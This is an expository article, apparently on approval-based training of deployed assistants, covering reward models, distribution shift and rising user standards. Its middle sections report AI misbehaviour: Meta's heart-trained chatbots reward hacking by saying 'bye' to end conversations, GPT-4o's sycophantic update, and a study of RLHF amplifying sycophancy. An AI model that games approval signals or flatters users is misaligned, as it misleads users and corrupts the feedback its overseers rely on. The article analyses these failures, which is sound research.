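# How approval rates drift when a deployed AI model learns from its users' ratings, and whether prior-shift correction helps

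## Approval labels, learned rewards and the approval base rate

An approval label is a yes-or-no signal from one user about one response, written y = 1 for approval and y = 0 otherwise. Companies that run AI assistants usually collect these labels from their users, for example through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each chat reply or by recording whether a programmer kept a code suggestion.

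Several companies train their models on these labels. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes using heart reactions at Meta. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training on accepted and rejected code suggestions at Cursor, which makes a code editor.

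### The model as a policy, and the loop around it

The terms for this kind of training come from reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025), in a textbook on learning from human feedback, defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a chat model, the state is the prompt, x, and the action is the whole response, a. The policy π(a|x) is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response to x. The model draws each response from this distribution, so the same prompt can get different responses. Training assigns each response a number, called the reward, and makes high-reward responses more likely and the others less likely.

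In a deployed product, training is a loop. The company serves the current policy to users and collects their approval labels. It uses the labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses in place of people. It then adjusts the policy towards high-scoring responses and serves the new version to users, who label its responses in the next round.

The feedback loop can be fast. Cursor's suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Jackson and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather the data for the next training step. For Composer, the company's coding agent, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, including testing with test suites before release. Speed matters for the suggestion model because its update rule works only on responses drawn from the policy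 being trained. Once that policy changes, the old labels apply to a model that users no longer see.

Some loops don't use a separate reward model. In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Showing it therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing exactly when p exceeds 25 per cent.

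Approval can enter the loop a second time, when a company decides whether to release a model. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users before release, and thumbs ratings are one of the things it measures. In April 2025, user approval therefore helped both to train the GPT-4o update and to clear it for launch. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days after release because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger.

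### Two kinds of reward model

The form of a reward model depends on the kind of feedback users give. The web edition of the same textbook, Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes ratings, which score a single response, from rankings, which order several responses to the same prompt. Developers usually train reward models on rankings, but thumbs, hearts and accepted suggestions are all ratings.

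For ratings the natural choice is a classifier, and Meta's model for hearts is one. Call a prompt together with the response to it an item, z. The classifier computes a score s(z) and converts it into a predicted probability of approval, p(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(z))). Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for one labelled item is

−[ y · ln p(z) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p(z)) ].

Under this formula, the loss is large for confident mistakes. If the user rejected a response, a prediction of 0.99 gives a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5. Suppose that 100 users rate the same item and 70 approve. The average loss is −[0.7 · ln p + 0.3 · ln(1 − p)], which is lowest at p = 0.7. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for each item therefore approaches the actual frequency of approval.

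The score s(z) is the log-odds of approval, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of approval. The odds are the probability of approval divided by the probability of disapproval, and their logarithm can be any real number.

| Probability of approval | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.10 | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 0.25 | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
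| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

The rows from 0.10 to 0.90 are 1.10 (ln 3) apart in log-odds, so each step triples the odds. This raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.75, but 0.75 only to 0.90. Adding the same constant to every item's log-odds therefore changes middling probabilities much more than extreme ones. It also keeps every probability between 0 and 1 and preserves the order of the items.

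For rankings the usual choice is a Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its standard form. Each response has a reward r(x, a), and the probability that a judge prefers response a to response a′ is

1/(1 + e^(−[r(x, a) − r(x, a′)])).

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over pairs in which a person has chosen one response. If two rewards differ by 1.10, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-reward response 75 per cent of the time, whether the rewards are 1.10 and 0 or 6.10 and 5. Two good answers can produce the same data as two bad ones, and Lambert notes that sometimes every response in a comparison is wrong. A Bradley–Terry model therefore does not estimate how often users approve of responses, whereas a classifier does, and its estimate can go out of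 date.

### The training objective and its solution

Either kind of model can supply the reward for the next step. For each prompt x, the usual objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, a) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over responses drawn from π. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) over responses drawn from π. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that are rare under π_ref. The number β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two main reasons for paying it: the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

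The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x, a)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove the formula, we rewrite the objective, which is the average of r − β · ln(π/π_ref), as the average of −β · ln(π/[π_ref · exp(r/β)]). The expression in square brackets is Z(x) times the policy in the formula, so the objective equals β · ln Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from that policy. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π matches the formula, so that policy maximizes the objective.

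Suppose two responses are equally likely under π_ref and have approval probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50. If the reward is the log-odds of approval, their rewards are 2.20 and 0. The new policy then gives the first response 90 per cent of the time with β = 1, 75 per cent with β = 2, and nearly 99 per cent with β = 0.5. Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change these percentages, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

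*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the formula as a belief update, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

That 2022 paper describes training as revising the original model in light of the reward. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text, so training approaches the formula in many small steps. The penalty is also less common than it used to be. Lambert reports that many training runs for mathematical and other reasoning tasks don't use it.

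### The approval function and the base rate

The same reply may please one person and annoy the next, so approval of an item is a matter of probability. The approval function, η_t(z), is the probability that a user who receives item z in period t approves of it. Write q_t(z) for the share of item z among everything that the product serves in that period. The approval base rate, b_t, is the average of the approval function over those items:

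b_t = Σ q_t(z) · η_t(z).

The shares depend on the prompts that users send and on the policy's responses to them, so each turn of the loop alters q_t. The approval function depends on the users and on what they expect. When the base rate changes between period 0 and period 1, the change splits into two parts:

b_1 − b_0 = Σ [q_1(z) − q_0(z)] · η_0(z) + Σ q_1(z) · [η_1(z) − η_0(z)].

The first part is the change in the items, evaluated with the old approval function (covariate shift). The second is the change in the approval function, evaluated on the new items (concept shift). The two parts add up exactly to the total change because the sum of q_1(z) · η_0(z) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels.

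In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two rates into a part due to the composition of the groups and a part due to the rates within each category. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently developed a regression version in 1973. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that Kitagawa's method is the special case of the regression version for yes-or-no outcomes and distinct categories, which is also the simplest case for approval labels.

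Suppose an assistant gives only short answers and worked answers, which set out each step. After an update, it gives more worked answers, and meanwhile users have become less likely to approve of them.

| Kind of answer | Share before | Share after | Approval before | Approval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Worked | 50% | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| All answers | 100% | 100% | 60% | 55% |

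The base rate has dropped by 5 points. Under the old approval function, users would have approved 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 80 = 70 per cent of the new mix of answers, so the change in items raised the base rate by 10 points. The change in the approval function then lowered it by 15. Someone who saw only the base rate would conclude that the update had made the assistant slightly worse, although it was a good deal better by the standard that users held at the time of training.

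The sizes of the two parts depend on the order of the calculation. If we start with the change in users, applying the new approval function to the old mix gives 50 per cent, a loss of 10 points, and the new mix then recovers 5. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) found that the order can also reverse the sign of a part. They compared deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of intensive-care records. At least one part changed sign in 27 subsets when they used linear regression, and in 76 when they used a pretrained transformer, although most of the reversals were not statistically significant. They advise analysts to report both orders. The same can happen with approval. If approval of worked answers had fallen to 30 per cent, below that of short ones, the move towards worked answers would count as a gain of 10 points under the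 old approval function and a loss of 2.5 points under the new one.

Calculating the 70 per cent in the example requires knowing what the earlier users would have thought of the later answers. That is easy with two broad kinds of answer, since the assistant gave both kinds in both periods. In practice, though, a retrained model may write answers unlike any it gave before, and these have no old labels. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) deals with a similar problem in prediction models by comparing the two periods only on inputs that both cover.

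### Who leaves a rating

The discussion so far assumes that every user gives a verdict. This is nearly true for code suggestions, since a programmer who sees one either accepts it or does not. Meta's labels record a 0 when a user doesn't respond, so they partly reflect the user's willingness to click. With thumbs ratings, a user who doesn't respond leaves no label, so the observed rate is an average over only the people who chose to rate.

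The response propensity is the probability that a user leaves any rating. If satisfied users rate with probability e_1 and dissatisfied users with probability e_0, the odds of approval among the ratings equal the true odds multiplied by e_1/e_0. For example, if the true base rate is 60 per cent, and 1 per cent of satisfied users and 3 per cent of dissatisfied users leave a rating, the observed rate is 33 per cent. If the propensity of dissatisfied users falls to 2 per cent, perhaps because a redesign has made the thumbs-down button harder to find, the observed rate rises to 43 per cent with no change in the answers or in users' opinions of them.

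Gaps of this size may well occur in practice. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system with an observed approval rate of 34 per cent and an estimated true rate of 83 per cent. The higher figure comes from a statistical correction, so it deserves some caution. If a single ratio of rating propensities explained the whole gap, dissatisfied users would have to be about nine times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

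A reward model trained in period 0 keeps applying that period's approval function, as estimated from the people who rated. If the observed approval rate later falls from 60 to 55 per cent, the model's owners have to decide what to do with it. They could leave it alone, lower all its log-odds by the constant that makes its average prediction match the new rate, or replace it with a model trained on the latest labels. The drop alone does not show whether the answers, the users' standards or the mix of raters changed.

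## When the answers improve and the judges stay the same

The simplest explanation for a change in the approval base rate is that the product now serves different items. Covariate shift is a change in the items, q_t(z), while the approval function η(z) stays the same for every item. (Statisticians call the inputs to a prediction covariates.)

Users can cause covariate shift by asking different questions. Training on approval also causes it, by design, because the model learns to give more of the responses that users are likely to approve. Successful training should therefore raise the approval rate even if no user changes their mind. A reward model that was accurate for every item before the shift is still accurate afterwards, and its average prediction rises with the observed rate.

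### The variance law

Take a single prompt. Suppose that in each round the company keeps only the responses that users approved of and trains the next policy to reproduce them in the same proportions. If the current policy gives response a with probability π_t(a), and users approve of it with probability η(a), the next policy is

π_(t+1)(a) = π_t(a) · η(a) / b_t.

Dividing by b_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new base rate is the average of η under the new policy, which is Σ π_t(a) · η(a)² / b_t. The average of a squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its average, so the sum is (Var(η) + b_t²)/b_t, and

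b_(t+1) = b_t + Var(η)/b_t.

Var(η) is the variance of the approval probability over the current policy's responses. A variance is never negative, so the approval rate can't fall under this scheme while the judges stay the same. Population geneticists know the equation as a form of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, with average fitness in place of the approval rate.

The relative gain in one round is Var(η)/b_t², so it can be large even when the base rate is low. If approval averages 0.1 per cent, a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points between responses raises approval by a quarter.

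With many prompts, the law applies to each prompt separately and the overall gain is the average of the separate gains, so only variation among responses to the same prompt contributes. Suppose users ask for recipes and tax answers equally often, and approve of every recipe with probability 0.8 and every tax answer with probability 0.4. The variance in approval probability over all items is 0.04, but the gain from training is zero, because all responses to the same prompt are equally likely to be approved and training doesn't change how often users ask about tax.

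### An example with two answers

Suppose the assistant has two possible answers to one prompt. Users approve of answer A 80 per cent of the time and of answer B 40 per cent of the time. The first policy gives each answer half the time, so the base rate is 60 per cent. Both approval probabilities lie 0.2 from this average, so the variance is 0.04 and the first gain is 0.04/0.6, or 6.7 percentage points.

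| Round | Share of A | Approval base rate | Variance | Gain in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 0.0400 | 6.7 points |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.0356 | 5.3 points |
| 2 | 80.0% | 72.0% | 0.0256 | 3.6 points |
| 3 | 88.9% | 75.6% | 0.0158 | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 94.1% | 77.6% | 0.0089 | 1.1 points |

Each round doubles the odds of A against B, because users are twice as likely to approve of A. The gains in the approval rate shrink as the replies become more alike. By round 4 nearly all of them are A, so further training on the labels changes little. Users in this example judge both answers exactly as they did at the start, so the leveling off does not mean they have become harder to please.

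The approval rate approaches 80 per cent and never exceeds it. Reweighting only changes how often the policy gives each of its existing answers, so this loop won't add a third answer, even one that 95 per cent of users would approve of.

Gains can grow before they shrink. If the first policy gives A only 1 per cent of the time, nearly all of its replies are B, so the variance is tiny and the first round adds only 0.4 points. The gains then grow until A's share reaches about 41 per cent, and shrink after that. A flat approval rate can therefore mean either that a good answer already makes up nearly all replies or that it is still too rare to raise the rate much.

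### The law with a penalty for moving away

Most training of this kind penalizes moving away from a reference policy, as described earlier, with coefficient β. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β). If the reward is ln η(a) and β = 1, the exponential equals η(a), so the optimal policy is exactly the result of applying one round of the reweighting above to π_ref.

Suppose instead that the reward is the approval probability itself. When β is large, exp(η/β) is close to 1 + η/β, and the gain in approval is approximately

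Var(η)/β,

with the variance taken under the reference policy. For any other reward r, the approximate gain is Cov(η, r)/β, where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with above-average approval also tend to have above-average rewards. A reward unrelated to approval would leave the approval rate where it was.

The approximation fails when β is small. In the two-answer example it gives these results:

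| β | Share of A | Exact approval rate | Approximate approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 63.9% | 64.0% |
| 0.5 | 69.0% | 67.6% | 68.0% |
| 0.2 | 88.1% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 98.2% | 79.3% | 100.0% |

The exact derivative of the approval rate with respect to 1/β is the variance of η under the policy at that value of 1/β, rather than under the reference policy. This variance falls toward zero as A becomes dominant, just as it does over repeated rounds.

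The choice of reward matters as well as the value of β. If the reward is the log-odds of approval and β = 1, A's share rises to 86 per cent in one step, because A's odds of approval (4 to 1) are six times B's (2 to 3).

The penalty limits movement only from the current reference. If the company makes its latest policy the new reference at every stage, and the reward does not change, n stages with penalty weight β lead to the same policy as one stage with weight β/n. Five stages at β = 1 would therefore bring the example to 75.2 per cent.

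### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues tested training on user approval with users of Meta's chatbot. They trained three policies from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward. The weight on the predicted probability that a user would give a heart was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then assigned users at random to one of the policies and counted hearts on at least a million prompts for each.

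Random assignment makes this a good test of covariate shift. The three groups of users came from the same population at the same time, so their standards were the same on average. A difference in how often they gave hearts must therefore come from what the policies wrote.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Change from weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
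| 95% confidence interval for the change | – | 0.7% to 18.7% | 18.7% to 37.4% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The confidence intervals treat every prompt as an independent trial. But Han and colleagues randomised users, not prompts, and one user may leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. A wider interval for the 28 per cent gain would very likely still exclude zero, but one for the 9.7 per cent gain might not, because its current interval nearly reaches zero.

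The reward model forecast these changes fairly well. Its average score on a fixed set of prompts was 18 per cent higher for the policy with weight 0.1 than for the one with weight 0, and 33 per cent higher for the policy with weight 0.3. Both figures lie within the intervals for the live test. The scores are far above the true heart rate because the training data contained extra hearts, but the extra hearts should leave relative changes roughly the same. Han and colleagues also looked back at ten earlier versions of the chatbot that they had not trained on hearts. The correlation between a version's average score and the change in its live heart rate was 0.95.

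We should expect this if the approval function was stable, but it is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. Each live figure compares two groups of users measured at the same time, so a general rise in users' standards would have affected both groups and largely cancelled out.

As heart rates rose, the most visible change in the answers was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks and almost no change in length. Heart rates rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The helpfulness score, from a reward model trained on expert annotators' judgments, fell by about 5 per cent at weight 0.1 and 16 per cent at weight 0.3.

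The policies also learned to end conversations. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was about twice as likely as an average message to receive one. Under the simple reweighting scheme, the share of such messages would double in each round, from 0.72 per cent to 1.44 and then to 2.88. The observed share was 2.8 per cent. An increase was to be expected, but the close match is partly luck, because Meta used a different procedure, repeatedly drawing four responses and training on the highest-scoring one.

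Some conversations became absurd. The policy with weight 0.1 answered one greeting with a farewell, and the policy with weight 0.3 kept replying "bye" when a user typed gibberish. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward through features largely unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. Both policies trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the policy with weight 0.

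The farewells can't explain much of the gain in hearts. Even if adding "bye" to a message doubled its chance of a heart, the extra farewells at weight 0.3 would have raised the overall heart rate by only about 2 per cent. The rest presumably came from the warmer tone, and whether that counts as an improvement depends on the conversation. A person who wants company may well be better off with a warmer reply. Hearts are little help in judging answers to factual questions, since Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses.

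### Approval and quality

The variance law has a more general form. Let g(a) be any numerical property of a response, such as its accuracy. The same derivation shows that one round of reweighting changes the average of g by

Cov(g, η)/b_t.

If g is approval itself, the covariance is the variance, so the change cannot be negative, but it can be for any other property. Suppose that answer A in the earlier example is a flattering reply that is right 50 per cent of the time, and B is a blunt one that is right 90 per cent of the time. Over three rounds, approval rises from 60.0 to 75.6 per cent while accuracy falls from 70.0 to 54.4 per cent. This happens with the same judges, and can happen even if the reward model predicts their approval perfectly.

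Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the corresponding result for training with a penalty. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the notation used here, the average of g changes by exactly

Cov(g, exp(r/β))/Z,

where the covariance is over responses drawn from the reference policy and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the same responses. The researchers apply this to sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed. If the reference policy agrees with probability p, the change in that probability is

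p · (1 − p) · (m_1 − m_0)/Z,

where m_1 is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing responses and m_0 is its average among correcting responses. If the model almost never agrees with a particular falsehood before training, p(1 − p) is close to zero and moderate training changes little.

The exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so whether training makes agreement rarer or more common can depend on how strong the training is. Suppose every correcting response has a reward of 1, while 99 per cent of agreeing responses have a reward of 0 and the other 1 per cent have a reward of 3. Agreement then has a much lower average reward. At β = 1, m_1 is about 1.2 and m_0 about 2.7, so training makes agreement rarer. At β = 0.25, where training is stronger, m_1 is about 1,630 and m_0 about 55, so training makes agreement much more common. A company that tests its reward under weak training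 could therefore get the opposite result when it trains harder.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement on factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

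They then drew several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more responses made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher on average, and less likely on the others. So the same reward can make a model more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority. In a separate comparison on the full set of prompts, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

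Those reward models learned from comparisons between responses. Thumbs ratings could be worse, because the person who wrote the prompt always judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias towards agreement is strongest in this case, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer a response that shares it.

The remedy they derive is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. Setting the penalty to β · ln(m_1/m_0), whenever that is positive, keeps agreement at its level under the reference policy and otherwise changes the trained policy as little as possible. This requires reliably detecting such agreement during training, which is hard when users only hint at what they believe.

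### Experiments with users

Two experiments from autumn 2026 measured users' ratings alongside the quality of the work. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two others had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer on a truthfulness test, the objective version was accurate 81.9 per cent of the time, the baseline 59.6 per cent, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent.

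About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and about 200 others used one for feedback on their emails. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. The final emails did not differ detectably in quality.

Participants did not rate the sycophantic versions above the baseline, either. If thumbs ratings followed the same pattern, training on them would push an objective assistant towards the baseline but do little to push it further, to extreme flattery. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a small advantage for flattery that training on millions of ratings could still exploit.

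In that experiment, the more accurate assistant did not produce better emails. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research found a case where the lower-rated assistant did lead to better work, reported in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They asked 297 workers to write two professional briefs each with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half of the workers had extra panels where they specified their goal and reader and then broke the task into parts before the assistant wrote a draft. The others used the same assistant without the panels.

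An AI judge scored all the briefs and rated those written with the panels 0.29 standard deviations higher. Human raters scored a random fifth of the briefs and found a larger difference. The workers who had used the panels also wrote better second briefs, by 0.21 standard deviations, when nobody had the panels. Yet they rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control.

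These workers' lower ratings may be a fair judgment of the experience, since they spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, and reported a higher mental load. They also couldn't compare their brief with the one they would have written without the panels. Both groups used the same language model, so the difference lay in the interface. A company that chose between the two designs by helpfulness ratings would have picked the one that led to worse briefs.

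### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI made a choice of this kind in April 2025, when it released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. According to the company, this and other changes in the update together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

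The covariance formula shows how this could happen. Under gentle training, agreement changes in proportion to its covariance with the total reward, which is the weighted sum of its covariances with the separate rewards. Suppose agreement has a covariance of −0.02 with the primary reward and +0.03 with the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has half the weight of the primary one, the total is −0.005 and training reduces agreement. If the weights are equal, the total is +0.01 and training increases it. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse the drift even if the users and both reward models stay the same.

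It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and OpenAI said in an early assessment that it believed each change may have contributed to the combined effect. The company reported no test that removed only the thumbs reward.

The evidence about the decision to release is firmer. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did the live test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The live test was a poor check on the thumbs reward because both measured much the same thing. If training has raised approval by making a model more agreeable, the agreeableness will also improve the model's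 results on a test of approval.

Two days after the release, the company realised something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, before the rollback began. It has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when live tests look good.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. This suggests that users may enjoy flattery on the first day but find it grating after a week, in which case the approval function itself would have changed. But OpenAI gave no approval rates for the days after the release. Alternatively, most users may have kept liking the replies, and a much larger audience may have noticed problems that the small test group had missed.

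## When the judges' standard rises

Concept shift is a change in the approval function, η_t(z), meaning that users judge the same item differently than before. The earlier formulas for the gains from training all assume that this function stays fixed. If it changes, the approval rate can fall even though the product is no worse, or stay level while the product improves.

A simple model shows how. Give each item a quality, v(z), on a numerical scale. A judge perceives this quality with some error, which covers differences in taste, mood and attention and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The judge approves of the item when its perceived quality exceeds the acceptance standard, r_t. The approval function is then

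η_t(z) = Φ((v(z) − r_t)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An item whose quality equals the standard wins approval half the time. Suppose that σ = 1 and the standard rises from 0 to 0.5:

| Quality of the item | Approval, standard at 0 | Approval, standard at 0.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 0.6% | −1.7 points |
| −1 | 15.9% | 6.7% | −9.2 points |
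| 0 | 50.0% | 30.9% | −19.1 points |
| 1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | −15.0 points |
| 2 | 97.7% | 93.3% | −4.4 points |

Every answer loses approval, but their ranking stays the same. Answers near the standard lose the most, so a product with many borderline answers loses more approval than one whose answers are clearly good or clearly bad.

Raising the judges' standard from 0 to 0.5 has the same effect on approval rates as keeping it at 0 while judges notice more flaws and perceive every item's quality as 0.5 lower. The verdict depends only on the difference between perceived quality and the standard, so approval labels alone can't show whether judges have raised their standard or are reading more closely.

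### A standard that follows quality

One reason for a standard to rise is that people get used to better answers. Suppose that the quality of a typical answer, v_t, grows by g in each period, while the standard closes a fraction α of the gap between itself and that quality:

v_(t+1) = v_t + g

r_(t+1) = r_t + α · (v_t − r_t).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a rule for the gap, d_t = v_t − r_t:

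d_(t+1) = (1 − α) · d_t + g.

The gap stops changing when it equals g/α. Any distance from that value shrinks by a factor of 1 − α in each period, so for α between 0 and 1 the gap settles there wherever it starts. The approval rate settles at

Φ(g/(ασ)).

With σ = 1, α = 0.1 and g = 0.05, the gap settles at 0.5 and the approval rate at 69 per cent. Halving the pace of improvement, g, lowers the rate to 60 per cent, and with no improvement it falls to 50 per cent. In this model, the steady approval rate depends on how fast the AI improves relative to how fast the judges adapt, α, and not on how good the AI is. Doubling both g and α therefore leaves the rate unchanged.

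When the approval rate is steady at 69 per cent, covariate shift and concept shift cancel. In each period, better answers add 1.7 points to the rate as measured by the old standard, and the rise in the standard subtracts 1.7 points.

The model's forecast depends on the kind of change. Every case in the table below starts from the steady state. In the third case, the judges' standard follows the whole category of products, so it keeps rising after one AI model has stopped improving. In the fourth, a single release improves quality by an extra 1, and progress then continues at the usual pace.

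| Periods later | Progress continues | All progress stops | One model stops, rivals continue | One extra leap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% | 93% |
| 10 | 69% | 57% | 50% | 80% |
| 20 | 69% | 52% | 31% | 73% |
| 30 | 69% | 51% | 16% | 71% |

After the jump, approval falls back nearly to its old rate, although the answers remain better than they would otherwise have been. A live test run only in the first few days would show the rise but not the decline.

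### Votes on unchanged AI models

Testing the model requires judgments of something that stays fixed while the rest of the category improves. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses voting records from Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two AI models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't directly affect the verdict.

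Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of models with fixed versions. Some of the models were dated versions that companies offer as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, and others had published weights. They left out names like gemini-pro because a company can replace the model behind such a name at any time.

The analysis used a threshold model like the one above, in which a voter chooses "both are bad" when the better of the two answers falls short of the voter's standard. A regression gave each pair of models its own baseline, so the estimated trend came only from changes in the verdicts on the same pair. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. In 2024 alone, it rose by 1.91 points a month.

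Approval of a single answer would fall at a slightly different rate from this. If voters rejected each of the two answers independently and with the same probability, a joint rate of 17.1 per cent would mean they rejected 41 per cent of single answers, with this figure rising by about 2 points a month. But the rejections are surely related, because the same person judges both answers to the same prompt.

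The trend also comes mostly from short periods. Voters cast 92 per cent of the votes in 2024, and half of all votes concern pairs that people judged over about two months or less. Chen and colleagues estimate a rise of about 21 points a year, but this figure combines many overlapping trends. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was slower, at 1.10 points a month.

Voters judged fourteen of the pairs at least 50 times in each of two periods, from May to October 2023 and from February to August 2024. All fourteen drew a larger share of "both are bad" votes in the later period, and the overall share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by about 1.5 points a month. This comparison uses no regression and gives nearly the same result. The fourteen cases are not fully independent, because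 several pairs share a model.

### The ranking of the models

Voters rejected more answers, but their preferences between the models hardly changed. In 2024 the stronger model of a pair won 66.5 per cent of the votes that chose a winner. The trend in this share was 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13), which gives a 95 per cent interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the total change over that year's 7.4 months of data. In the same months, the share of "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, the share of votes for one answer fell by almost as much, and ties stayed level.

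If voters had generally become less attentive, the stronger model's share would have moved towards 50 per cent, so the flat trend counts against that explanation. The share was less steady in 2023. It fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when few people voted and the site had only a small set of early models, and then partly recovered.

Chen and colleagues expected the ranking to hold because judges can choose between two answers on the same screen without remembering a standard. The threshold model does not guarantee that the ranking will hold. When the standard rises, some comparisons no longer produce a decisive vote, and the stronger model's share of decisive votes stays level only if it would have won those comparisons about as often as the rest.

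### Returning voters and newcomers

The pool of voters may have changed over these months, and less enthusiastic voters could produce the same trend even if nobody changed their mind. Chen and colleagues therefore followed individual voter identifiers. Among the 24,508 identifiers that appeared over at least a month, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month. This is the closest comparison in the study, but it is much less precise, with a standard error of 0.68 from 11,642 votes.

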